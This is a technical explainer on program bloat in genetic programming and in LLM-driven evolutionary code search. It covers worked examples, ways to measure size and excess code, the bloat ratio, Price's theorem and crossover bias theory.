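# Program growth and bloat in evolved and learned AI systems: measuring, explaining, limiting and auditing it

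## How programs are evolved and learned, and what counts as bloat

Genetic programming produces computer programs by artificial evolution. A computer keeps a population of candidate programs, tests each one on a task, and makes new candidates by recombining and altering the better ones. John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992) established the field. Around the same time, practitioners noticed that their programs often kept growing long after they had stopped improving, and they called this bloat. Researchers now report similar growth in programs that language models rewrite, in codebases that coding agents extend, and in formal proofs from models trained by reinforcement learning. This growth matters most to people who must read a program before relying on it.

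### One generation of genetic programming

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) works through a run small enough to follow by hand. The goal is a formula whose values match x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The user supplies the building blocks, which are the variable x, random constants between −5 and 5, and the four arithmetic operations. Every program is a tree of these blocks, with an operation at each branching point and a variable or constant at each tip. The program 1 + (x × x), for example, has a plus sign at the top (the root). Its left branch is the constant 1, and its right branch is a multiplication sign with two x's beneath it. The tree has five nodes, and the number of nodes is the usual measure of its size.

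The run begins with four random trees. The computer scores each by adding up its absolute errors at 21 values of x, so a lower score is better.

| Random tree | What it computes | Nodes | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 1 + (x × x) | x² + 1 | 5 | 11.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 3 | 17.98 |
| x × (−1 − (−2)) | x | 5 | 28.7 |

None of them is right, but some are less wrong than others, and selection needs nothing more than that. (Four is a toy number. Poli and colleagues advise a population of at least 500, and a typical run lasts ten to fifty generations.)

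Next the algorithm picks parents. Most systems use tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and makes the one with the best score a parent. Only the ranking counts, so a program that is barely ahead wins as surely as one that is far ahead, and a single outstanding program cannot fill the next generation with its children. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) used tournaments of seven in a population of 500. With those settings, the best program enters a given tournament with probability 1 − (1 − 1/500)^7, or about 1.4%. If no other program ties with it, it wins every tournament it enters, so it is picked about 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% if parents were picked at random. Mediocre programs still occasionally become parents, when a draw contains nothing better. The four-program run uses an older rule that picks parents with a probability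 proportional to fitness, but the effect is similar.

Most children come from subtree crossover. The algorithm picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the subtree at the first parent's node with a copy of the subtree at the second's. For example, if the parents are 1 + (x × x) and (x + 1) − 0, replacing the first x in x × x with the subtree x + 1 produces the child 1 + ((x + 1) × x). This multiplies out to x² + x + 1, which has zero error. The child has seven nodes, up from five in the first parent.

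Crossover can just as easily shrink a program. In the same generation, crossover replaces the subtree x + 1 in (x + 1) − 0 with x, leaving the three-node tree x − 0. On average, crossover inserts as much code as it removes, so it does not by itself explain why populations grow.

Mutation changes a single parent, most commonly by replacing a random subtree with a newly generated random one. Here it replaces the 2 in 2 + 0 with x ÷ x. Division by zero is defined to return 1, so the new program always returns 1, and the error falls from 17.98 to 11.0. The fourth member of the new generation is an unchanged copy of (x + 1) − 0. In ordinary runs, crossover produces about 90% of the children, mutation about 1%, and copying most of the rest. The new generation replaces the old one, and the loop repeats until a program is good enough or the budget runs out. Poli and colleagues note that their example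 is contrived, because real runs almost never succeed after one round and are not guaranteed to find an exact answer.

### Programs as lists of instructions

Trees are the original form, but many systems evolve linear programs, which are lists of instructions that the computer executes in order. Each instruction reads values from registers (numbered storage slots) and writes its result to a register. If r0 holds the final answer, this program computes x² + 1:

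    r1 = x × x
    r2 = x + 7
    r0 = r1 + 1

The middle line doesn't affect the output, since no later line reads r2. Crossover on linear programs swaps a stretch of one instruction list for a stretch of another. The stretches usually differ in length, so these programs can grow as trees do, unless the designer fixes the length of all programs. Linear programs can also consist of machine code, which a processor executes directly. They can then run several orders of magnitude faster than trees that need an interpreter.

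### Language models as the source of variation

A random change to working code usually breaks it, and random changes rarely produce a repair that needs several matching edits at once. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random changes with edits from a language model. They trained the model on diffs, which are records of programmers' edits to files on GitHub, each paired with a short message describing the edit. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model outputs an edit of the kind a programmer might make. To compare it with ordinary mutation, they planted up to five bugs in a short function that computes the parity of four bits, then counted how often a single edit fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it never succeeded in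 100,000 trials. The model, a small one with 300 million parameters, could fix all five. The experiment tested only repair, so it does not show whether a model's edits keep programs short.

The rest of the evolutionary loop is almost unchanged. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages that such systems share. A database stores the programs found so far with their scores. The system picks parents from it, favouring high scorers. A language model then proposes an edit to one parent's code or combines ideas from several parents. Finally, an evaluation function runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system of this type an evolutionary coding agent.

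The programs in these systems are much longer than x² + x + 1. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares two systems from Google DeepMind. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves a whole file of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from a stronger model. Readability is little concern in a ten-line program, but when there are several hundred lines, working out which ones contribute to the result becomes a practical problem.

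### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the programs. The model makes many attempts at a task, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward. For code, the checker may be a set of tests. For a formal proof, which is written in a language that a machine can verify, it is a proof checker such as Lean. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. After many rounds, the model writes differently on every task, including tasks that were not in its training.

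AlphaEvolve, by contrast, does not change its language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a paper on a problem about patterns in matrices, distinguishes it from methods that adapt a model's parameters to the problem being solved. This affects where growth can build up. In an evolutionary search, the programs grow as edits accumulate, and a new run starts small again. Reinforcement learning would change the model itself, so if longer answers earn reward more often, for whatever reason, training makes them more common everywhere. Some projects combine the two methods. Lehman and colleagues evolved programs that describe simulated walking robots, trained a new model on the results, and used reinforcement learning to adapt the robots it generated to different terrains.

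### What counts as bloat

Poli and colleagues define bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness", where fitness is the score the search uses to choose between programs. They warn against equating growth with bloat. A run starts from tiny random programs, and for most problems no tiny program can satisfy every test case, so the population has to grow before it can succeed. The step from 1 + (x × x) to 1 + ((x + 1) × x) added two nodes and eliminated the error. If the run had continued and produced (1 + ((x + 1) × x)) + (x − x), the four additional nodes would have been bloat, because the tree would have computed exactly what it did before.

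Bloat therefore describes how a program grew. Size alone does not make a program bloated, and the finished text alone does not show whether the last thousand lines added improved the program enough to justify their inclusion. What counts as "significant" is also partly a matter of judgement, since a hundred extra nodes might add a small gain in accuracy that one user needs and another would never notice. Whether a program counts as bloated can also depend on the unit used to measure its size.

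Whether growth counts as bloat also depends on which fitness is measured. A formula can grow by fitting random noise in its training data. Its training score keeps rising, so on a strict reading of the definition it is not bloating, although its predictions on new data may be getting worse. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, include performance on unseen data among the things that growth should improve. That seems the better standard for anyone who plans to use the program, but a program can still have bloat without overfitting, or the reverse.

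Trained neural networks mostly fall outside the definition, because their designers normally fix the number of parameters in advance and training changes only the values. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, similarly distinguish conventional regression, which assumes a formula's form and tunes its coefficients, from genetic programming, which also searches for the form. This kind of growth therefore appears in a network's output, such as code and proofs, but it can also appear in the network itself when a method evolves its structure. Poli and colleagues describe one such method, parallel distributed genetic programming, in which programs are graphs. With numerical weights on its links, such a graph can represent a neural network.

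### Effective code, inactive code and introns

Much of the code that accumulates in a bloated program has no influence on its output. In x + (y − y), for example, the subtree y − y is always zero, so the program returns x. The x is effective code because it influences the output, while y − y is inactive code. Banzhaf and Bakurov distinguish two ways code can be inactive. The unused line r2 = x + 7 in the linear program above is structurally ineffective because its result never reaches the output, and a simple scan of the registers finds it. The result of y − y does reach the output but doesn't change it, so finding it takes some algebra or a comparison of outputs. They call this second type semantic, and report that bloat in trees is mostly semantic, while bloat in linear programs is mainly structural.

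Whether code is active can also depend on the inputs. A branch that runs only when x exceeds 100 is inactive in every test with x between −1 and 1. Deleting it won't change the results of those tests, but the program may behave differently in use.

Langdon defines an intron strictly as a subtree that cannot affect the output even if crossover alters it. In x + (y − y), the subtree y − y is not an intron, because changing its second y to 3 gives x + (y − 3), which is a different function. In x + (0 × (y − 3)), however, the subtree y − 3 is an intron, because any number that replaces it is still multiplied by zero. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) gives the example of a block of code inside an "if" statement whose condition is never true. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any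 part of a program that does not influence the output. Langdon's narrower sense is useful because one leading explanation of growth is that introns protect a program's children from damage, which depends on whether changes inside them are harmless.

Effective code can become a very small fraction of a program. Langdon evolved trees without mutation for a logic problem with six binary inputs. One run lasted 5,355 generations, until a tree reached his limit of a million nodes, but the effective code in that run averaged 497 nodes. Banzhaf and Bakurov would describe this as growth of the genotype, the structure that crossover and mutation act on, while the phenotype, the part that determines behaviour, stays small.

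### When researchers noticed it, and what it costs

Koza's 1992 book already mentions the tendency towards needlessly long programs. Poli and colleagues describe a typical pattern that emerged during the early 1990s, in which average program size stays roughly level for a number of generations, then starts to grow quickly, usually with no matching rise in fitness. Bloat is still a problem, and *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (Trujillo, 2026) tests a new method on formula-finding tasks that are known to be difficult for standard systems because of it.

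The most obvious effect of program growth is longer computing time. Poli and colleagues estimate that an experiment's running time is proportional to the product of the number of runs, number of generations, population size, average program size and number of test cases. One run of 50 generations, with 500 programs averaging 20 nodes and the 21 test values used above, requires about 10.5 million node evaluations. If the average rises to 2,000 nodes, the same run requires more than a billion. Larger programs also take more memory and run more slowly once in use.

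Bloat also makes programs harder to read, which undercuts a main reason for evolving them. People can inspect an evolved formula in a way they can't inspect a neural network's weights, but Banzhaf and Bakurov observe that unnecessarily large trees make inspection difficult, if not impossible.

Bloat is less certain to harm generalisation, meaning performance on new data. Nomura and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a formula's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data, when the search allows trees of up to s nodes and has m data points. Two terms in the limit grow with s. The term for fitting numerical constants grows as √(s/m). The term for choosing one of the N allowed tree structures grows as √(log N / m), and log N rises roughly in proportion to s. Quadrupling s therefore about doubles both terms unless the data grow as well. This is a worst-case guarantee,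 which Nomura and colleagues call possibly conservative, and it shows that larger trees could generalise worse, not that they do. Adding y − y to a formula, for example, leaves its predictions unchanged on any data. Added code can do harm when it fits noise, or when it is inactive on the training inputs but changes the output on new ones.

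## Measuring size and deciding whether growth is bloat

Deciding whether growth is bloat requires records of program size and fitness over the same part of a run. Researchers usually choose a unit of size before the run starts. At regular intervals, they log every program's size, its fitness on both the training cases and held-out cases that the search never uses, and an estimate of how much code is effective. They can then compare the growth in size with the gain in fitness.

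### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Usual subject | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Trees | How much each node does: one may be an addition, another a call to a long routine |
| Depth (levels from the root to the furthest tip) | Trees | How bushy the tree is |
| Instructions | Linear programs | How often each one runs: a five-instruction loop can execute millions of times |
| Lines | Source code | How much each line holds, and whether it is code, comment or blank |
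| Tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) | Model-written code and proofs | Which differences come only from long variable names or from the way a particular model splits text |

Depth is the loosest of these measures. If every function takes two inputs, a tree with 17 levels can have as few as 33 nodes or as many as 131,071. Trees of similar depth also differ in size in practice. *neat Genetic Programming* (Trujillo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2015) compared several ways of evolving formulas on nine test problems, with 30 runs of each. On two of the problems, standard genetic programming produced trees of nearly the same average depth (17.9 and 18.1 levels), but one population averaged 97.6 nodes and the other 44.0. The study also capped depth at 20 levels. Near such a cap, recorded depth levels off even if the trees keep gaining nodes.

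Line counts have a different problem, which is that there is no agreed rule for what to count. Alpernas, Feldman and Peleg (2020) point out that the only well-defined version counts everything, including blank lines and comments, and few people want that number. Researchers therefore count differently, and figures from two papers can differ by an order of magnitude for that reason alone. A line count is still usable within one project if the same tool applies the same rules throughout, and token counts need the same consistency.

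None of these units measures how hard a program is to understand. In experiments on reading code, developers did better with long functions with a regular, repetitive structure than with shorter, irregular versions of the same functions. For whole codebases, scores for verbosity and structural erosion measure more than size.

### What to log

The mean program size in a population can be misleading. In the standard runs of Trujillo and colleagues, program sizes often split into several clusters by the end, and the mean can fall between clusters, at a size that few or no programs have.

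Silva (2011), in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, shows what a full distribution can reveal. She evolved formulas that predict how much of an oral drug dose reaches the bloodstream, and logged how many programs of each length every generation contained. Standard runs went on producing very small programs long after most of the population had moved to much greater lengths. She also examined a size control that was supposed to give more places to the lengths with the best average fitness. The log showed that it was actually spreading programs almost evenly over all lengths, which nobody had intended and which the mean would not have revealed. (One quirk of such logs is harmless. Formulas built only from two-input operations always have an odd number of nodes, so every even length stays empty.)

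Fitness needs two columns, one for the training cases and one for held-out cases, because the training score alone cannot reveal overfitting. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) describes a measure of overfitting that uses both scores. The measure is zero if a program does better on the held-out cases than it does on the training cases, or than the best program so far did on the held-out cases. Otherwise, it is the current gap between the two scores minus the gap for that earlier best program. Suppose the best program so far had a training error of 5 and a held-out error of 6, and the current one has errors of 3 and 8. The gap has grown from 1 to 5, so the overfitting is 4. Dabhi and Chaudhary note that the result depends on how the data were split, and they prefer to divide the data into three parts, which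 are used to train the programs, to pick out the overfitted ones, and to estimate the final error. The third part is needed because held-out cases that help to choose a program no longer give an unbiased estimate of its error.

Effective code takes more work to estimate. The most direct method is to replace one subtree at a time with a constant and check whether any output on the recorded inputs changes. However, adding up the subtrees whose replacement changes nothing overstates the inactive code. If a program returns the larger of two identical subtrees, either can be removed without changing the output, but not both. Removals therefore need to be checked in combination.

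The proportion of crossovers that leave fitness unchanged can be measured without extra evaluations, because the search already computes every child's fitness. Banzhaf and Bakurov cite several studies in which this proportion was large. If it rises during a run, inactive code is probably accumulating. This is only a rough guide, because crossover can also leave fitness unchanged by replacing effective code with an equivalent piece, or by changing the output in a way that doesn't affect the score.

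### The bloat ratio

Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, proposed a single number for the comparison of growth with gain. It divides the relative growth in mean size by the relative improvement in mean fitness, and measures both from generation zero. If S(g) is the population's mean size at generation g and E(g) is its mean error, then

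    bloat(g) = [(S(g) − S(0)) / S(0)] ÷ [(E(0) − E(g)) / E(0)]

At generation zero this would be 0 ÷ 0, so the measure simply assumes that a run starts without bloat. Here is an invented run:

| Point in the run | Mean size | Mean error | Relative growth | Relative improvement | Bloat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 10 | | | 0 |
| Middle | 60 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 10 |
| End | 120 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 0.21 | about 24 |

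The ratio rises in the second half, as it should, because the programs doubled in size while barely improving. But it understates how bad the second half was, because a ratio measured from generation zero mixes the growth that accompanies better solutions, which Silva (2008) calls healthy in *Controlling Bloat*, with whatever growth comes later. Measured from the middle of the run, growth is 1.0, improvement is 0.0125, and the ratio is 80.

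No value of the ratio, including 1, separates bloat from useful growth. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so when programs have both grown and improved, the ratio is at least as large as the relative growth. If a problem needs 100 nodes and the run starts from 10, a perfect solution with exactly 100 nodes still scores 9. The ratio is useful for comparing runs on the same problem from the same start, or stages of one run.

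It also breaks down when the improvement is small or negative:

- If size goes from 20 to 22 while error falls from 10 to 9.99, the ratio is 100. A run that added two nodes scores four times as badly as the one that added a hundred.
- If size triples to 60 and error *rises* to 10.5, the ratio is −40. This is bloat at its plainest, and a reader who looks for high values will miss it.
- If size halves to 10 and error rises to 12, both parts are negative and the ratio is 2.5, which looks like mild bloat in a population that shrank.

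Outliers cause a less obvious failure. Silva found extremely unfit programs in almost every generation when she tested a drug-related problem. Suppose that 499 programs have an error of 10 and one has an error of a million. The mean error is about 2,010, and it falls by 99.5% when selection discards that one program, though no program has improved. From then on the denominator stays close to 1, and the ratio measures little except growth. Using the median error instead of the mean mostly fixes this.

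A plot avoids the need for a ratio. Silva plotted the best training fitness against the population's mean length, with one point per generation, and made a second plot for fitness on the held-out cases. A steep fall in the curve means that error is dropping with little growth in size, while a flat stretch means that programs are growing without reducing error. If the training curve is still falling but the held-out curve has flattened or turned upwards, the extra code is probably fitting noise. For most purposes, this is better evidence than the ratio. To justify added length, a fall in error should at least exceed the variation between repeated runs.

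### Size and functional complexity

A long program can compute a very simple function. Adding x − x to x fifty times gives a program with 201 nodes, but its graph is a straight line. The formula sin(100 × x) has only four nodes, yet it goes through about 32 full waves between −1 and 1. Researchers use the term functional complexity for the irregularity of the function a program computes, regardless of the program's length.

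Vanneschi and colleagues proposed a measure of complexity based on curvature. Dabhi and Chaudhary describe the calculation as joining neighbouring outputs with straight lines and adding up the absolute changes in slope. Outputs of 0, 1, 2, 3 at evenly spaced inputs have slopes of 1, 1, 1 and a complexity of 0. Outputs of 0, 1, 0, 1 have slopes of 1, −1, 1 and a complexity of 4. If there are several input variables, the calculation treats each one separately. The result also depends on where the samples lie, and widely spaced samples can miss the waves of sin(100 × x) entirely.

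A puzzle about overfitting motivated such a measure. Many researchers had assumed, following the minimum description length principle, that the best model is the one that takes the least information to write down. On that view, curing bloat should also cure overfitting. Vanneschi and colleagues pointed to results showing that either problem can be cured without curing the other. In Silva's drug experiment, for example, the mean program length stopped growing when she forced an even spread of lengths, but the programs still overfitted. Their held-out fitness was best partway through the run. By the end, their training fitness was significantly better than that of the other methods, but their held-out fitness was not significantly different.

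Evidence that functional complexity indicates overfitting is mixed, although one would expect a formula that fits noise to produce a wiggly curve. *An Empirical Study of Functional Complexity as an Indicator of Overfitting* (2011) tested the slope-based measure and a second one based on how regular the function is at each point. Both were generally poor indicators, though the second seemed useful in extreme cases. In 2021 Vanneschi and Castelli tried a measure of whether inputs that lie close together produce outputs that lie close together. Searches that optimised this measure along with error did better on new data than standard genetic programming, but they also used a second technique against overfitting, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the complexity measure alone.

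In *Evaluation Time Control*, Sambo and colleagues use a program's running time as a proxy for its complexity. To show that size alone is not enough, they start from populations in which every program has the same size but the functions differ. Running time can rank these programs, which a size count cannot do. Their time-controlled searches produced more accurate models than size-controlled ones on both training and test data, sometimes with slightly larger programs. Neither size nor functional complexity can therefore replace the held-out column in the log when deciding whether growth is bloat.

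### Why nobody can measure the excess exactly

The ideal measure of bloat would compare a program with the shortest program that does the same thing. Dabhi and Chaudhary mention a measure of this kind for test problems with a known answer, which subtracts the complexity of the target formula from that of the evolved one. A positive result means the program is larger than it needs to be.

Even when the answer is known, the right target size is not obvious. One standard test problem, x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, takes 19 nodes when written out term by term with additions and multiplications. The nested form x + x × (x + x × (x + x × x)) takes 13. If the constant 1 is available, (x + x × x) × (1 + x × x) takes 11, so the 19-node version is at least eight nodes too long even though it contains no inactive code. Counting inactive code can therefore miss much of the excess. Showing that 11 is the minimum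 would mean ruling out every smaller tree.

No procedure can take any program and return the shortest one that behaves identically. Suppose one could. For any program P that needs no input, we can write a program Q that runs P and then returns 0. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything, so the procedure must output the shortest program that never returns anything. In a typical language, that is a bare endless loop, or one of a short fixed list if several programs tie. If P finishes, Q returns 0, so the procedure must output something else. Checking the output would therefore show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the shortening procedure cannot exist.

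The proof does not apply to some restricted languages. A logic formula with six inputs has only 64 possible input combinations, so a computer can check whether two formulas are equivalent. It could in principle try every formula in order of size, but with four two-input operations there are already about 6 × 10¹⁸ trees of 21 nodes.

Every estimate of excess code is a lower bound. If someone shortens a 1,000-node program to 400 nodes without changing its behaviour, at least 600 nodes were unnecessary, and perhaps many more. If the equivalence check covered only the test cases, the bound holds only for those cases.

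### Common errors

**Comparing runs that start at different sizes.** Two runs both finish at 60 nodes, and in both the error falls from 10 to 8. The run that started at 10 nodes has a bloat ratio of 25, and the run that started at 30 has a ratio of 5, although the final programs are equally large and equally good. In one published comparison, Trujillo and colleagues started their own method from trees of three levels and standard genetic programming from trees of up to six, because standard runs from three levels performed worse and bloated just as much. When the starting sizes have to differ, comparing final sizes is fairer than comparing relative growth.

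The size of the best program can differ greatly from the population average. On x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, the best program in the standard runs of Trujillo and colleagues had a median of 19 nodes, while the population average had a median of 104.1. The search probably found an exact answer early and kept it while the other programs grew. A rival method had a smaller population average (67.7) but a larger best program (90.5), so which method looks more bloated depends on the measure, though neither difference was statistically significant. The best program's size matters to whoever has to read the result, while the population average matters for how much computing the search needs and what it is likely to produce next.

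Some size controls create and test many programs for each one they accept. Silva warns that the amount of computing in one generation can therefore differ enormously between methods, and suspects that some apparent gains in fitness came simply from more search. Comparing runs by the number of programs evaluated is fairer than comparing them by generation.

Code can seem inactive only because the test cases never needed it. A check for a zero denominator, for example, looks like excess if no test case has a zero there. Anyone who reports a figure for inactive code should therefore also report the inputs used to measure it, so that later auditors can tell which conditions those inputs left out.

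## Tracing growth to selection and crossover

When logged program sizes grow without a matching gain in fitness, the next step is to find out whether the variation operators produce children that are larger than their parents on average, or whether selection tends to pick larger programs as parents. For subtree crossover, an exact equation implies that any systematic growth has to come through selection.

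### The size evolution equation

Poli and colleagues give the equation in this form in their *Field Guide*:

    E[μ(t + 1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here μ(t + 1) is the mean program size in the next generation, and E stands for its expected value, the average over many repetitions of the same random step. The sum runs over every size ℓ, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of size ℓ from generation t. The right-hand side is therefore the average size of the selected parents.

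Crossover doesn't change the mean program size on average, because its gains and losses cancel. Suppose it combines a three-node tree with a five-node tree, and all operations take two inputs. The subtrees of the three-node tree have 3, 1 and 1 nodes, an average of 1.67. Those of the five-node tree have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 nodes, an average of 2.2. If the three-node tree is the first parent, it loses 1.67 nodes on average and gains 2.2, so the child averages 3.53 nodes. If the five-node tree is the first parent, the child averages 4.47. Both orders are equally likely, so the overall average is 4, the same as the parents' average.

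This works only if crossover is symmetric, meaning that the chance of cutting a tree at a given node does not depend on whether the tree is the first or second parent. An operator biased toward cutting at branching points rather than tips is still symmetric if the bias is the same for both parents.

Subtracting the current mean gives the expected change:

    E[μ(t + 1) − μ(t)] = Σ ℓ × (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

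Φ(ℓ, t) is the proportion of programs in the population that have size ℓ. If selection picks parents at random, p equals Φ for every size and the expected change in mean size is zero. For the mean to rise, selection must pick some smaller programs less often than their share of the population, and some larger programs more often.

### Price's theorem and a five-program example

The equation is a special case of a theorem that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Price's theorem gives the change in the average of any trait z from one generation to the next:

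    change in mean z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E[w × Δz] ÷ w̄

In this formula, w is an individual's fitness, w̄ is the mean fitness, and Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the average across individuals of the deviation from mean fitness multiplied by the deviation from the mean trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) rewrote the size evolution equation to show its connection to this formula, with program size as the trait. Under symmetric crossover, the expected value of the second term is zero, which leaves only the covariance.

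The two calculations agree for a population of five programs. Selection is fitness-proportionate, so each program's chance of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the population's total fitness, which is 20.

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Size × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 3 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 7 | 4 | 20% | 1.40 |
| 9 | 6 | 30% | 2.70 |
| 11 | 6 | 30% | 3.30 |

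The mean size is 7, and the last column adds up to 8.3, so the expected growth is 1.3 nodes. The covariance gives the same result. The sizes deviate from their mean by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the fitnesses deviate from their mean of 4 by −3, −1, 0, 2 and 2. The products of these deviations are 12, 2, 0, 4 and 8, and their average, 5.2, is the covariance. Dividing it by the mean fitness gives 1.3.

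With tournament selection, w must be the expected number of times selection picks a program, not the program's raw score. If each tournament draws two programs with replacement, the chances in the table become 4%, 12%, 20%, 32% and 32%, and the expected mean size is 8.52.

Strong selection is not enough to cause growth. If the five fitnesses were 1, 4, 10, 4 and 1, selection would pick the middle program half of the time, but the covariance with size would be zero and the expected mean would stay at 7. Nor does a positive covariance prove that growth is bloat, since early growth is often useful. Bloat is harder to explain because the covariance has to stay positive after fitness has stopped improving. (The theorem also has a practical use, since Poli and McPhee derive from it a size penalty, covariant parsimony pressure, that can hold the mean at a chosen target.)

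### How crossover spreads sizes out

Crossover preserves the mean size but changes the rest of the distribution. In a population where every tree has three nodes, crossover removes the whole tree a third of the time and a single tip otherwise, and it inserts a whole tree or a tip with the same probabilities. After one generation, 2/9 of the children have one node (a single variable or constant), 5/9 have three and 2/9 have five, so the mean is still three.

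Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, worked out where this process leads if it continues without selection. Their formula applies when every operation takes the same number of inputs and crossover picks every node with equal probability:

    Pr{n} = (1 − a·p) × C(an + 1, n) × (1 − p)^((a − 1)n + 1) × p^n

- Pr{n} is the proportion of trees with n operations. Such a tree has an + 1 nodes in total.
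- a is the number of inputs that each operation takes, which is 2 for binary trees.
- C(an + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from an + 1.
- p is a constant that depends on the mean size μ. For binary trees, it equals (2μ + 1 − √(4μ + 5)) ÷ (4(μ + 1)).

Statisticians call this a Lagrange distribution of the second kind. For binary trees with a mean of 31 nodes, p is (63 − √129) ÷ 128, or about 0.4035. A tree with no operations is a single node, and by the formula such trees make up (1 − 0.807) × 0.5965, or 11.5%, of the population. Another 8.3% of trees have three nodes and 6.7% have five, so more than a quarter of the population has five nodes or fewer. Only 1.8% have exactly 31 nodes. Half have 17 or fewer, and a small number of very large trees raises the mean to 31.

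The formula comes from a recipe for growing random trees. Starting at the root, each node becomes an operation with probability p or a tip with probability 1 − p, until every branch ends. Poli, Langdon and Dignum reasoned that repeated crossover breaks up any correlation between different parts of a tree, and this recipe produces trees without such correlations. The recipe alone did not match an earlier result for operations with one input, so they multiplied each tree's probability by its size. In 2006 they had no general proof that this was right.

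A short argument shows that crossover preserves the resulting distribution, though not that every population reaches it. Suppose we pick a tree from the distribution and then a random node in that tree. The distribution weights each tree by its size, but the chance of picking any particular node in the tree is divided by that size, so the two effects cancel. The subtree below the chosen node therefore has the distribution that the recipe would give, whatever the rest of the tree looks like. Crossover replaces this subtree with another from the same distribution, so the distribution of whole trees stays the same.

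Simulations suggest that the formula holds for large populations. One started with 100,000 binary trees of exactly 31 nodes each and applied crossover alone for 500 generations. The final sizes matched the formula closely, as they did for operations with one, three, four and five inputs.

Real systems often mix operations that take different numbers of inputs. *Sub-tree Swapping Crossover and Arity Histogram Distributions* (Dignum and Poli, 2010) describes the earlier formula as exact when all operations take the same number of inputs. For mixtures, earlier work had only an approximation based on the average number of inputs.

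### Crossover bias theory

The crossover bias theory, which Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli published in 2007, combines this spread of sizes with selection. Crossover keeps producing tiny trees, which can rarely do the task. If the target is x² + x + 1, for example, a one-node tree can only return x or a constant. Selection therefore passes over most tiny trees, so the parents it picks are larger than average. Crossover preserves this higher mean but produces new tiny trees, which selection also passes over.

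The effect can be large. If tree sizes follow the limiting distribution with a mean of 31 nodes, and selection never picks a tree with five nodes or fewer but picks at random among the rest, the parents average about 41 nodes. If crossover then restored the limiting distribution around the new mean, 22% of trees would again have five nodes or fewer, and the next round of selection would raise the mean to about 52. This calculation probably overstates the speed, because a normal run has only one round of crossover between selections. Banzhaf and Bakurov report that the 2007 paper found growth was worse when crossover could redistribute the sizes before selection acted.

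In this calculation, a tree with 500 nodes has no advantage over one with seven. Growth requires only a minimum size below which programs do badly, not useful extra code or inactive code that protects a program's children. Tiny trees also become rare slowly as the mean size increases. Quadrupling the mean only about halves the share of one-node trees, which still make up 0.9% of the limiting distribution at a mean of 3,100 nodes.

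In *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008) tried to fix two weaknesses in the original theory. It assumed a population large enough to contain every relevant program size, but a population of 50 with a mean of 3,100 nodes would usually contain no one-node trees. It also did not explain what it means for short programs to be unfit. The refined theory compares short and long programs using samples in which fitter programs are more likely to appear, since these resemble what a search encounters. Under this theory, bloat should occur only on problems where short programs score worse in such samples, and it should be slower in smaller populations. Experiments on two standard test problems agreed with the refined theory.

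### Experiments that remove the small programs

A more direct test is to stop small programs from becoming parents when there is no task. In *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits* (2008), Dignum and Poli did this indirectly, by penalising repetition. They gave every program the same score, so selection by score had no effect. Once a program had appeared a set number of times, they barred further copies of it from becoming parents.

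This rule mainly affects tiny programs because so few different ones exist. The 2006 study gives an example in which the mean program size is about 27, and its figures correspond to two kinds of tip and two operations. In that example, crossover produces any particular one-node program about once in 16 attempts, but any particular 21-node program less than once in 77 million.

The populations grew even though there was nothing to solve, and they grew more when the rule allowed fewer repeats. Even an allowance of 200 appearances greatly increased the average size. Dignum and Poli also tested the rule with ordinary selection, on a problem in which programs steer a simulated ant towards food. A strict rule accelerated growth. The reverse rule, under which a program could compete normally only after it had appeared several times, reduced growth significantly.

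These results show that preventing small programs from becoming parents is enough to make the programs in a population grow. They do not show how much this contributes to growth in an ordinary run. Some of the growth may also come from the rule's reward for novelty, since there are many more possible large programs than small ones, and a larger program is therefore more likely to be new.

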